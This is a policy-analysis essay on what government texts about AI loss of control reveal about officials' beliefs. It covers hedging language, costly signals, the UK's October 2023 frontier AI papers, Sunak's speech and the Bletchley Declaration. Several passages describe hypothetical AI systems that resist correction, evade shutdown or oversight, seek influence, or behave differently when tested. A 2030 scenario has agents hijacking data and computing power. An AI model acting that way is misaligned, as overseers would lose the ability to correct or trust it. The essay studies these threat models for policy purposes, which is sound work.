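# What government statements on AI loss of control reveal about policymakers' beliefs

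## What "loss of control" means and how to read belief from an official text

In AI policy, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry early in the history of computing. It first became a subject of summit diplomacy in November 2023, when governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration that mentions, among other risks, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Versions of the idea have since appeared in a speech by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, in a European Union code of practice and in a Californian statute.

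Officials nearly always qualify what they write about AI loss of control. They say that the risk is uncertain, that experts disagree about it, or that nobody can rule it out. This makes it hard to infer what policymakers actually expect, because the same cautious sentence could come from a minister who fears the outcome, a diplomat who wanted to please the host of a summit, or a civil servant with no opinion who wrote down what scientists had told the department. To tell these cases apart, we need exact terms, so that it is clear what the official affirmed, and some account of when words are evidence of what a speaker thinks.

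### Loss of control and its neighbours

The definition above follows the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an expert assessment that the governments at Bletchley initiated. The definition in the report's main chapter on loss of control is slightly stricter, since regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". A customer-service chatbot that starts insulting people meets neither definition, because its operator can switch it off.

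Looser definitions are also in use. The European code of practice, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents alongside the expert definition, describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that its developer can still shut down but can no longer reliably direct would arguably count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also starts from a broad idea, the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, then narrows its inquiry to systems that seek power and resist correction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries have a common, clear definition.

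Because the term is vague, readers of official texts can credit policymakers with beliefs they don't hold. A minister might affirm a "risk of losing control" while thinking of a model that ignores instructions, and a reader might take the phrase to mean human extinction.

Researchers distinguish passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop exercising real oversight, although the AI does nothing to resist it. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK Parliament's upper house, says this could happen because AI decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to supervise, because people trust automated answers too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee. In the active form, the AI system itself undermines oversight, for example by disabling a monitoring tool or concealing what it has done. The first edition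 of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment, says researchers had paid the most attention to active and unintended cases. An official who means only the passive form is making a much more familiar claim, close to old complaints about letting the computer decide.

Misalignment is AI behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. It can arise because developers specify a goal that poorly represents what they want, or because a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an example of the second cause, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This failure was not a loss of control. For misalignment to lead to a loss of control, the system would also need the ability to evade its overseers,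 and people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access to do damage.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. It can overlap with loss of control, since a person could deliberately build a system that nobody can control, but the two risks are mostly distinct. Official texts tend to join them in one sentence. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", which a government that believed only in the misuse risk could sign honestly. British texts usually attach both risks to "frontier AI", the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Some texts add that people could lose control through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement.

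Human control over weapons is a separate matter, although diplomats discuss it in much the same vocabulary. It concerns who holds authority, specifically whether a person must approve a decision to fire and how well a commander has to understand a system that picks out targets. A weapon can work as its makers intended with no human in the decision, and keeping a human in every military decision would not stop a misaligned system from running loose elsewhere. The House of Lords gave AI in weapon systems a committee of its own, which reported in December 2023. So when a government pledges that humans will stay in control of AI, the reader first needs to establish which AI it means. A promise to keep a person in charge of a nuclear launch concerns that government's own chain of command, and officials could make it even if they thought the idea of an AI system escaping its developers was absurd.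 The two subjects overlap where armed forces hand over decisions too fast for anyone to check, which would be a passive loss of control.

### Three readings of the same sentence

A statement about loss of control can be read in three ways. It may reflect sincere belief, meaning that the officials behind it think loss of control has a real chance of happening, even a small one. It may be a diplomatic courtesy, included to satisfy a host, an ally or a lobby, with no further consequences. Or it may reflect officials' deference to scientific uncertainty, meaning that they hold no view of their own and repeat what experts agree and disagree on.

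Each reading implies different further evidence. Officials who believe in the danger should be willing to spend money or accept limits because of it, and should keep raising it with audiences that would rather hear about growth. If officials are only being courteous, their statements should depend on the venue, with strong language at a summit on safety and none at the next one. If they are deferring to scientists, their statements should reflect the scientific literature, including its disagreements, and the wording should change when a new assessment comes out.

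Real statements rarely fit a single category. In February 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked how the government coordinates its preparations for loss-of-control scenarios. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, replied in *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026) that "many experts" take the possibility seriously. Taken alone, that is deference, a claim about experts. But he also described research into evasion of human control at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a funding consortium distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to human goals. This funding suggests that somebody in the department believes the experts may be right. However, he did not describe any mechanism for coordinating departments, which the member had asked about, and a cynic could read the whole answer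 as politeness to Parliament.

Belief is also hard to separate from deference because most people form their beliefs about subjects like vaccines or bridges by trusting those who have studied them. An official who trusts a group of experts and learns that they put some risk at 5% now believes the risk is about 5%. She differs from an official who merely defers if she reasons and acts as though the figure were true. Courtesy is also compatible with belief, since a guest may put a sentence into a communiqué because the host asked for it and also think it correct.

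A government also consists of many people, and may have no single belief for its documents to express. A security chief may worry about autonomous AI while the finance ministry thinks of it only as a source of growth, and the published text is what both were willing to approve. Narayan's answer hints at this. He had told Parliament in December 2025, in words quoted by the House of Lords Library, that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". The opening phrase reappeared in March almost unchanged, which looks like an agreed departmental line, and such a line is weak evidence of what the person who signed it privately thinks.

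Governments also have aims that have little to do with what they think AI will do. *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, by Robert Jervis, describes how states project images of themselves, accurate or not, to help them reach other goals. A country that hosts a summit on AI gains more standing if the danger seems grave. A country behind in the technology may like talk of restraint because restraint would mostly bind the leader, and the leader may cite the same danger to justify keeping chips or models from a rival. A government with these motives may still believe what it writes, but one that didn't believe it could have had good reason to write the same thing.

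### Cheap talk and costly signals

Students of international relations have long studied a similar problem, which is how one state can tell whether another means what it says. They use "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and bind nobody, so a liar can send them as easily as an honest party. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one answer to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s the United States had to make its threat to fight for distant interests believable, and Schelling proposed that a state could do this by tying its own hands, leaving itself little or no way to back out.

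Jervis shifted attention to the observer. His 1970 book separates signals, which a state can issue "on the cheap", from indices, which are evidence of how it will behave because they are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the state is. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes the distinction as an attempt to combine Schelling's work on bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people manage the impressions they give. A sentence about AI in a declaration is a signal in this sense, while the number of scientists a ministry employs to work on loss of control, year after year and without advertising them, is closer to an index.

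The standard division of costly signals comes from Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can sink costs, which means spending in advance what they can't recover whatever happens next; his example is mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating what he calls audience costs, the penalties that voters and other domestic audiences will impose if a leader fails to follow through. In his model leaders never bluff with either type of signal. Public money for an AI research institute is a sunk cost. A manifesto promise ties hands, at least in principle, but only if an audience is watching and cares. The Labour Party promised British voters in 2024 that it would introduce binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. When the House of Lords Library prepared its briefing for a debate in January 2026, the Labour government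 had published no such legislation.

Fearon's theory concerns leaders signaling their willingness to fight in crises between states, so it needs adjusting before it fits AI policy, where the question is what officials believe. More important, an act is evidence of a belief only if someone without that belief would have had less reason to do it. AISI also studies risks unrelated to loss of control, so a minister who thought loss of control was science fiction could still support its budget as a whole. Its spending on control and alignment teams is better evidence, because a minister worried only about misuse would have less reason to fund them.

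Talk can also be more informative than the word "cheap" suggests. Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled negotiations in which a threat may damage the whole relationship between two states, including matters unrelated to the dispute. A state that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk, so a threat is some evidence that the state cares, even if making it carries no direct penalty. By the same logic, a sentence about AI that annoys a powerful ally is more informative than one that pleases it. The risk of ridicule can make a statement more informative too. Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, raised the prospect of AI systems that might evade human control, then immediately acknowledged "the risk of hype and scaremongering" and said he would choose his words carefully, which suggests that he knew he was risking ridicule.

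International agreements fall somewhere in between. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, names commitment and costly signalling as two of the main ways institutions might influence what states do. Both are weak in a declaration that imposes no duties but would be strong in an agreement to admit inspectors.

### Hedges

A hedge is wording that limits a claim, and hedges in this field come in three sorts. A hedge by probability indicates how likely something is, as in "unlikely". A hedge by source attributes the claim to others, as in "some experts believe". A hedge by evidence describes the state of knowledge, usually with "cannot be ruled out". "Some experts believe" is true even if the writer thinks those experts are wrong, and "cannot be ruled out" is true of anything with a chance above zero. Only "unlikely" expresses the writer's own estimate, and then only if the word has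 a settled meaning.

Intelligence services found out early that people can agree on an expression of likelihood and still disagree about the odds it conveys. In March 1951 American analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of policy planning at the State Department asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had meant. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted his questioner, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, later surveyed how people understood such words and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents,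 but much disagreement about the others.

Kent's remedy was a table that gave each phrase a range of odds. His own service never made it compulsory, partly because colleagues he called the poets preferred phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which suggest odds without stating them. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar table, the Probability Yardstick, which British analysts now use.

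| British yardstick | Range | Nearest phrase in Kent | His odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | none | |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Probable | 75%, give or take 12 |
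| Highly likely | about 80–90% | none | |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 |

British analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its probability. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the subject is changing. An analyst can give a remote chance with low confidence, meaning that the odds look small but new information could easily change that estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also separates the two. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability, while its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", reflect how good the evidence is and how far studies agree. Even these two systems define "likely" differently, as at least 66% for the IPCC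 and about 55 to 75% for British analysts.

Readers can look up what calibrated hedges like these mean, but most government statements on loss of control don't define their hedges. When diplomats from more than two dozen countries agree on "may", they can each have a different probability in mind, as the members of Kent's board did. The diplomats also work in more languages and have less time, so their "may" can't be reliably converted into a number.

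Kent did defend the vague word "possible", used without an adjective, for events that an analyst can describe only as neither certain nor impossible. He thought the word might prompt readers to make contingency plans if it was kept for serious matters, but would lose that effect in a text full of trivial possibilities. "Cannot be ruled out" often serves the same purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, on which experts disagree widely. For an official who accepts that description, leaving out the odds may be more honest than giving them.

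### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures illustrates that a government's signature on a hedged statement reveals little about its beliefs, while an act that requires it to give something up can reveal much more.

Suppose that in 30 of 100 governments, the people who decide on AI believe in the danger of losing control of it. An observer who knows nothing else about a given government should put the chance that it believes at 30%. Now a summit produces a heavily hedged sentence. Say 90% of the believers would sign it, as would 70% of the non-believers, who see no harm in it. That makes 27 believing signatories and 49 unbelieving ones. Believers are then about 36% of the signatories, so on learning that a government signed, the observer should raise the estimate from 30% to about 36%.

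Next comes a law that costs money, angers an industry and limits what the government itself may do. Half of the believers would pass it and only 10% of the rest, which gives 15 believing governments and 7 unbelieving ones. The share of believers among those that pass the law is 15 out of 22, about 68%. This is Bayes' rule:

P(belief | act) = P(act | belief) × P(belief) ÷ [P(act | belief) × P(belief) + P(act | no belief) × P(no belief)]

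The strength of the evidence about belief depends on the ratio between the two groups' readiness to act, regardless of how solemn the sentence sounds. That ratio is 90 to 70, or about 1.3, for the signature and 50 to 10, or 5, for the law, so the law is stronger evidence.

In the same example, the governments that pass no law include 15 believers and 63 non-believers, so inaction lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 19%. Half of the believers never legislate, perhaps because they lack a majority or fear falling behind a rival. Signing five such declarations would raise the estimate to about 60% if each signature were independent evidence. But a government that signs once out of courtesy will probably sign again for the same reason, so the true figure stays much nearer to 36%. If the law also contained popular measures against deepfakes, so that 40% of non-believers passed it too, believers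 would make up 15 of the 43 governments that passed it. That is about 35%, so passing the law would be about as weak a sign of belief as signing a declaration.

The example simplifies by treating a government as one mind and by grouping courtesy and deference together as "no belief". It also depends on guesses about what non-believers would do. When people disagree about a real document, they are often disagreeing about those guesses.

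### What a small probability looks like on paper

A hedge can be a sincere estimate rather than a polite form of disbelief. An official who puts the chance of loss of control at 2% would truthfully write in a public document that it is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. (A British intelligence analyst would have to write "remote chance", since "unlikely" in the yardstick means about 25 to 35%.) Someone who puts the chance at one in a million or one in four could write the same sentence.

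Her 2% estimate also doesn't limit her to small measures. If a precaution would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, a simple calculation of expected losses justifies spending up to a hundredth of the damage it might prevent, which is a very large sum when the damage is a national catastrophe.

Governments reason this way about other hazards. To enter the assessment behind Britain's public list of national risks, an event generally needs evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A 2% chance spread evenly over twenty years is about one in a thousand a year, a hundred times that threshold. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government describes a total failure of the electricity network as "highly unlikely" but "still possible", and takes the risk seriously enough to ask operators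 of critical sites to make sure their backup generators work.

The comparison is only partial. Engineers know how a power grid fails, and the guide draws on a collapse in Spain and Portugal in 2025, whereas estimates for loss of control rest on argument and on experiments with systems that may differ from future ones. The British register also treats AI differently. In *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) was asked whether the register's next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. He replied that the existing edition already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, a category for long-term problems such as climate change. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method and does not plot them on the chart of likelihood and impact that it uses for blackouts and floods.

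### Questions to put to each text

What an official statement can show about belief depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who speaks? A security chief who raises the subject in a speech of his own has chosen to do so. A minister answering a question from Parliament usually signs what officials have drafted. The closer the words are to one identifiable person, the more they can reveal about what that person thinks.

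2. Who had to agree? In a negotiated text, one whose wording several governments had to accept, each party can strike out what it dislikes. The result is roughly the strongest wording to which nobody objected, and it may understate what some signatories believe and overstate what others do.

3. Which hedge does the text contain? A low probability in the writer's own name is a claim about the world. "Experts believe" puts the claim on somebody else, and "cannot be ruled out" leaves the odds open.

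4. What did anyone commit to? Money, legal duties and limits on the government's own freedom count for more than a promise to keep talking, provided that a government indifferent to loss of control would have been slower to accept them.

5. Does the wording change with the evidence or with the host? The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require intelligence analysts to state whether a key judgement is consistent with earlier ones or departs from them. Ministers and diplomats have no such duty, so the reader has to lay successive texts side by side. Wording that hardens after a new scientific assessment points to belief or deference, and wording that appears at one summit and vanishes at the next, with the science unchanged, points to courtesy. The hard cases are those in which a new host and new findings arrive in the same month.

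## The British government's frontier AI risk papers of October 2023

On 25 October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published three papers on the risks of the most advanced AI. They discuss loss of control at much greater length than the declaration governments signed at the summit. British officials also didn't need other governments to agree to the wording, so the papers should be a better guide to what people in the British government thought.

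### The papers and their standing

The main paper is the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), subtitled "a discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". It reviews what AI models could do in 2023 and how they might improve, then covers societal harms, misuse and loss of control. A panel of eight outside experts commented on it.

Annex A is *Future risks of frontier AI*, by the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. The office's staff worked on the subject from April to September 2023 with help from more than 50 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Officials from 18 public bodies, ranging from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ to the Food Standards Agency, also contributed or commented.

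Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is a short security assessment. In the announcement that accompanied the papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, officials said Annex B's sources included intelligence assessments.

Annex A also contains short versions of five scenarios for 2030. The full version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, came out only in April 2025, as Annex C.

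### The argument in the discussion paper

The section on loss of control in the UK government's *Frontier AI* begins with two ways it could happen. People could hand over important decisions until it becomes very hard to take them back, or AI systems could actively seek influence. These are the passive and active forms, although officials didn't use those names. They added that handing over decisions would make it easier for AI systems to gain more influence.

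Officials wrote about passive loss of control mostly in their own voice. They stated without a hedge that organisations "are already deploying misaligned AI systems", citing recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients. They argued that people keep giving such systems more control because they are cheaper than human judgement or at least as good, and that the incentive to use AI grows as it improves. Users also trust it too much. In a Deloitte survey, 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct. Once much of the economy depends on AI, restoring human control becomes expensive and perhaps risky, because AI may have changed complex systems in ways that are hard to understand. Society could then drift away from its own long-term interests without any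 developer having intended this. Officials compared the problem to climate change, which is difficult to stop even though many people can see it happening.

Officials could make this argument confidently partly because they used "misaligned" broadly. A medical algorithm that recommends the wrong prescription may simply be inaccurate, and the hospital can stop using it. The examples show that organisations rely on flawed software, but not that people will be unable to take back control. When officials reached that claim, they switched to "could" and "may".

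For the active form, they set out two requirements. An AI system would need a disposition to reduce human control, and it would need the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person who, for example, gives the system the goal of preserving itself. It could also come from goals that nobody intended:

1. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system doesn't pursue unintended goals, and researchers have seen many examples of such behaviour in the lab.
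2. Many possible unintended goals would be easier to achieve if humans had less control. (The footnote here cites *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.)
3. Future systems may consistently act to advance their goals, so a system with an unintended goal might try to reduce human control without anyone telling it to.

Officials presented the first two steps as facts and hedged the third. They then reported that some researchers doubt anyone can assess how plausible such scenarios are, while others believe AI development leads to them by default.

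The papers' evidence on capabilities was modest. Users of a companion chatbot had quickly come to trust it, and one described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships". In an experiment with 1,500 participants, people who wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated model moved towards the model's opinion. Models could keep up a lie in simple games of deception. No system could survive and copy itself across the internet without human help, but AI agents could do some of the tasks involved. Officials concluded that these capabilities weren't enough to pose significant risks at the time, and noted that some people thought AI would probably never become capable enough to do so.

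Even a system with the disposition and the skills would need some control over military, financial or similarly important systems to cause a catastrophe. The section ends by calling this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Those words mean that it hasn't happened and that people disagree about it, but they don't indicate how likely it is. They also seem to apply only to a catastrophe, since officials had already described the gradual handover of decisions as under way.

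### Who is doing the hedging

The table sorts the main hedges in the discussion paper and Annex A by kind.

| Claim | Wording | Kind of hedge |
|---|---|---|
| People will hand over important decisions | "may increasingly hand over control" | Possibility in the officials' own voice, without odds |
| AI systems will seek influence | "some experts are concerned", "this is contested" | Source, then state of the debate |
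| Loss of control is improbable | "many experts thinking the likelihood is very low" | Probability, attributed to a source |
| Loss of control could happen | "many experts are concerned" | Source |
| Loss of control could be catastrophic | "hypothetical and hotly disputed" | Evidence |
| AI could pose an existential threat (Annex A) | "insufficient evidence to rule out" | Evidence |
| An existential threat is improbable (Annex A) | "many experts see this as highly unlikely" | Probability, attributed to a source |

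Officials never gave a probability of losing control in their own name, either because they had no estimate or because they chose not to publish one. They did give judgements of likelihood about misuse. In the same discussion paper, they wrote that AI "will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers, a judgement they took from Annex B, and that it was likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse. The paper therefore gives official judgements of likelihood where an intelligence assessment was available and otherwise reports what experts think. This is the best evidence in the paper that officials were deferring to experts.

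The deference wasn't perfectly even-handed, though, because the footnotes treat the "many experts" on each side differently. The footnote for the sceptics cites a single article, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, on the harm that AI already causes. The footnote for the worried side describes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as "the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time". It also quotes a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and mentions that the heads of three leading AI companies and more than 100 AI professors signed it. Someone who thought the worry was silly probably wouldn't have written that footnote. But the sceptics had no equally quotable joint statement, so the imbalance may only reflect the sources available.

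In their introduction, officials named a different danger as the "overarching risk", which was that people would lose trust in AI and permanently miss its benefits. They said they discussed the other risks to prompt action that would secure those benefits. They directly stated one belief on the government's behalf, that more research into AI risk is needed, and in their conclusion they said the risks require this research "regardless of likelihood". People can accept that recommendation whether they expect a catastrophe or have no idea what to expect.

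### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

The Government Office for Science addressed whether AI could pose an existential threat, which it defined as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. The discussion paper mostly avoids this question. In its summary, the office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future AI that is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled.

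Taken literally, this claim is very weak. Officials could just as accurately have written that there was insufficient evidence to conclude that AI poses an existential threat. Their wording puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger, which is some sign that they didn't want readers to dismiss it.

According to the summary, many experts consider an existential threat "highly unlikely". The body of the annex instead describes a "very low likelihood", with few plausible routes by which the threat could become real. At the end of the annex, officials printed the Probability Yardstick, which defines "highly unlikely" as 10 to 20%. By that definition, many experts would put the chance of extinction or collapse at about one in seven, which would be extraordinary for sceptics. The phrase is most plausibly ordinary English describing other people's opinions. Neither wording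 specifies a period, and a 1% chance by 2030 is a very different claim from a 1% chance by 2100.

Annex A also lists what would have to happen. In the summary, AI systems would need to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The body of the annex is less restrictive, because it describes three routes to catastrophe and only one of them requires an AI system to avoid being corrected or switched off:

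- Misalignment: a self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goals in a way that harms people.
- Single point of failure: one company gets so far ahead that its model controls several key systems, or underlies the models that do, and they fail in unexpected ways.
- Overreliance: people become irreversibly dependent on systems they don't fully understand, and can't control the failures.

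If people relied too heavily on an AI system, its off switch might still work, but using it would do too much harm. An existential threat therefore looks harder to bring about in the summary than in the body of the annex.

The experts named five capabilities that would raise the risk: autonomy, evading shutdown or oversight, cooperating with other capable AI systems, self-improvement, and situational awareness, which might lead a model to behave differently in training than in use. They agreed to some extent on this list, but not on when such capabilities might arrive or whether developers would have to build them in deliberately. Estimates of when AI might match people at most mental tasks ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

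The office treated these experts' views critically. It warned that many of those predicting such AI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investment was "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said. It also judged that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. Yet the office itself included the loss of human control and oversight among eight categories into which future risks were likely to fall.

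One of its five scenarios for 2030, "Advanced AI on a knife edge", is largely about this danger. A company releases a system that seems able to do almost any mental task. Its testers can't tell whether it behaves well or has noticed the test, and some researchers fear that it could start improving itself beyond anyone's control. In another scenario, AI agents hijack data and computing power to finish the tasks that users set them. The remaining three are mainly about unemployment, crime and AI that disappoints. The Government Office for Science called all five plausible, but said that they weren't predictions and that it had deliberately left out benign futures to test policies against difficult ones. It later acknowledged that it had developed the scenarios quickly for the summit and might have missed some evidence.

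### The silence of the security assessment

Annex B doesn't mention loss of control of AI. It covers cyber-attacks, fraud, disinformation, weapons instructions and the careless use of AI in important systems. Its closest remark is that there will almost certainly be unanticipated risks, including some that arise because AI systems are hard to predict.

The annex leaves out loss of control, which suggests that none of the security officials with access to secret intelligence thought it urgent. The omission reveals little about whether they believed in it, because the annex covers only the key risks to 2025, about 18 months ahead. Even the discussion paper, which gives loss of control its own section, says that the systems of 2023 lacked the necessary capabilities. An analyst who expected a catastrophe in the 2030s would have left it out of a forecast to 2025, as would one who thought the idea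 absurd.

Security terminology may also have played a part. The UK government defined a "threat" in this annex as a malicious risk involving "an actor with intent". That definition covers a criminal using a chatbot but not an AI system that escapes its developers' control by accident, although such a system could still have come under the annex's broader definition of a risk. Intelligence agencies exist largely to study hostile people and states, so it isn't surprising that their assessments were most useful on misuse.

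### Disclaimers and reviewers

The discussion paper begins with a notice that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) or the views of the review panel. Annex A has its own label, "Not a statement of government policy". The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), the web page that hosts the papers, repeats the point.

These disclaimers mean that nobody could hold a minister to anything in the papers. They aren't evidence that ministers disbelieved the section on loss of control, because the disclaimers apply equally to every other page, including the statement that AI could speed up drug discovery and the warning about cyber-attacks, both of which ministers were happy to repeat.

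*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's update of the 2023 scenarios, supports this reading. It still describes itself as "not a statement of government policy", but in the foreword the chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, hopes that the scenarios will serve as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking" on AI. A document can therefore carry this disclaimer and still be intended to guide planning across government.

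The panel is better evidence of how officials approached the subject. Bengio had warned publicly about catastrophic loss of control. Paul Christiano had spent years working on how to align AI with human intentions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had argued against treating extinction as an urgent priority, and Sara Hooker ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere. The other members were William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid, an expert on the safety of engineered systems. The department's decision to invite both Narayanan and Christiano suggests that it was trying neither to alarm readers nor to avoid the subject.

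With reviewers like these, a paper is likely to attribute opposing views to "many experts" in each case. That looks like deference to scientific disagreement. It was also convenient, because a host government could give the paper to summit guests of any persuasion without defending a view of its own. We can't tell from the text alone which motive mattered more.

### Sunak's speech

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October that carried no disclaimer. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that the easy speech, the one he really wanted to give, would have been about its opportunities. He thereby presented his warning as more credible because it was hard to give, but any speaker can say that a speech is hard to give.

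Sunak also warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He placed this outcome among the most unlikely and extreme cases, acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. The speech was more careful than the nickname "Dr Doom" suggests, though Heale (2023), in the Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought the name suited him at certain points. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) presents the line about extinction as his own opinion, but he was quoting the experts' statement in the discussion paper's footnote.

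Officials had reported in the papers that many experts thought the likelihood of loss of control was very low. Sunak added his own judgment, calling the risk unlikely but saying that the consequences would be very serious if it happened. His statement is consistent with a sincere belief in a small probability, though he gave no figure.

His incentives were mixed. He was about to host a summit on AI safety, which would look more important if the danger was grave. But he also attracted mockery from a magazine that is usually friendly to his party, and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that he was too concerned with speculative catastrophes. (After leaving office he sought clearance to become a senior adviser to the AI company Anthropic, as recorded in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. This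 reveals little about his beliefs in 2023, since both a worried man and an enthusiast might want the job.)

Sunak's actions were mixed too. He used the speech to announce the AI Safety Institute, which cost public money, but he also said that Britain "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate". His reason, quoted in City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, was that it was hard to regulate something without fully understanding it.

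### From discussion paper to policy

The government's response to its consultation on AI regulation, published on 6 February 2024, was a statement of policy. Ministers kept the discussion paper's three groups of risks but renamed the third, loss of control, "autonomy risks". The new name is milder because it refers to a product feature that many customers want rather than something that happens to people.

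In its response, the government took up the case for research more than the papers' other arguments. It gave the AI Safety Institute a central role in studying advanced models and promised £10 million to help regulators build expertise. It imposed no new legal duties on the companies developing the most capable models. Existing regulators would apply general principles within their own fields, and the companies would continue to make voluntary commitments.

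Ministers accepted that AI would eventually require legislation in every country, once understanding of the risks had matured. This made the scientific uncertainty in the October papers a reason to wait. It is a respectable reason, because a law written in ignorance might burden companies without making anyone safer. But a minister who wanted to put the subject off could give the same reason, and the government would itself decide when understanding was mature enough. It had not introduced a bill by the time it lost the general election of July 2024.

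## The Bletchley Declaration and the summit statements that followed it

On 1 November 2023, a week after the British government published its risk papers, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint declaration at Bletchley Park. British officials had written the risk papers alone, but the declaration was negotiated, so its wording mostly shows what governments with very different laws and interests could all tolerate. To learn more about what any one government believed, we have to look at how the wording changed during drafting, what its delegation said in its own speeches, and what it signed at later summits.

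### The sentence on control

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses the word "control" twice. In the main passage, the governments wrote that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse" of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Nearly every part of this sentence makes the declaration easier for governments to sign.

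The Bletchley Declaration says that "substantial" risks "may arise". A risk is already only a possibility, so "may arise" adds a second layer of uncertainty. "Substantial" describes how bad the outcome could be, not how likely it is. Officials with very different estimates of the likelihood could therefore sign the declaration.

The governments joined misuse and control with "or", so the sentence is strictly true even if only misuse is dangerous. The adjectives "intentional" and "unintended" are also opposites, so together they cover almost any way AI could do harm. A diplomat could read the pair as a catch-all rather than a specific warning about AI that escapes its developers' control.

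"Issues of control" is much weaker than "loss of control", because an issue can be small. The phrase also leaves out who has the issue, so it could refer to people gradually handing over decisions or to an AI system resisting them. The words "relating to alignment with human intent" narrow it to misalignment. Read strictly, this excludes people becoming helplessly dependent on a system that does exactly what they ask. The governments also didn't specify whose intent they meant, though a developer, a user and a government ministry might want different things from the same chatbot.

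The governments then stated as fact that these issues exist partly because the capabilities of frontier AI "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". In their discussion paper, British officials had instead argued that AI systems with unintended goals might have reason to reduce human control. Someone who accepts the British argument might want to limit what companies build, but someone can accept the declaration's explanation and want only more research. Accordingly, the governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks.

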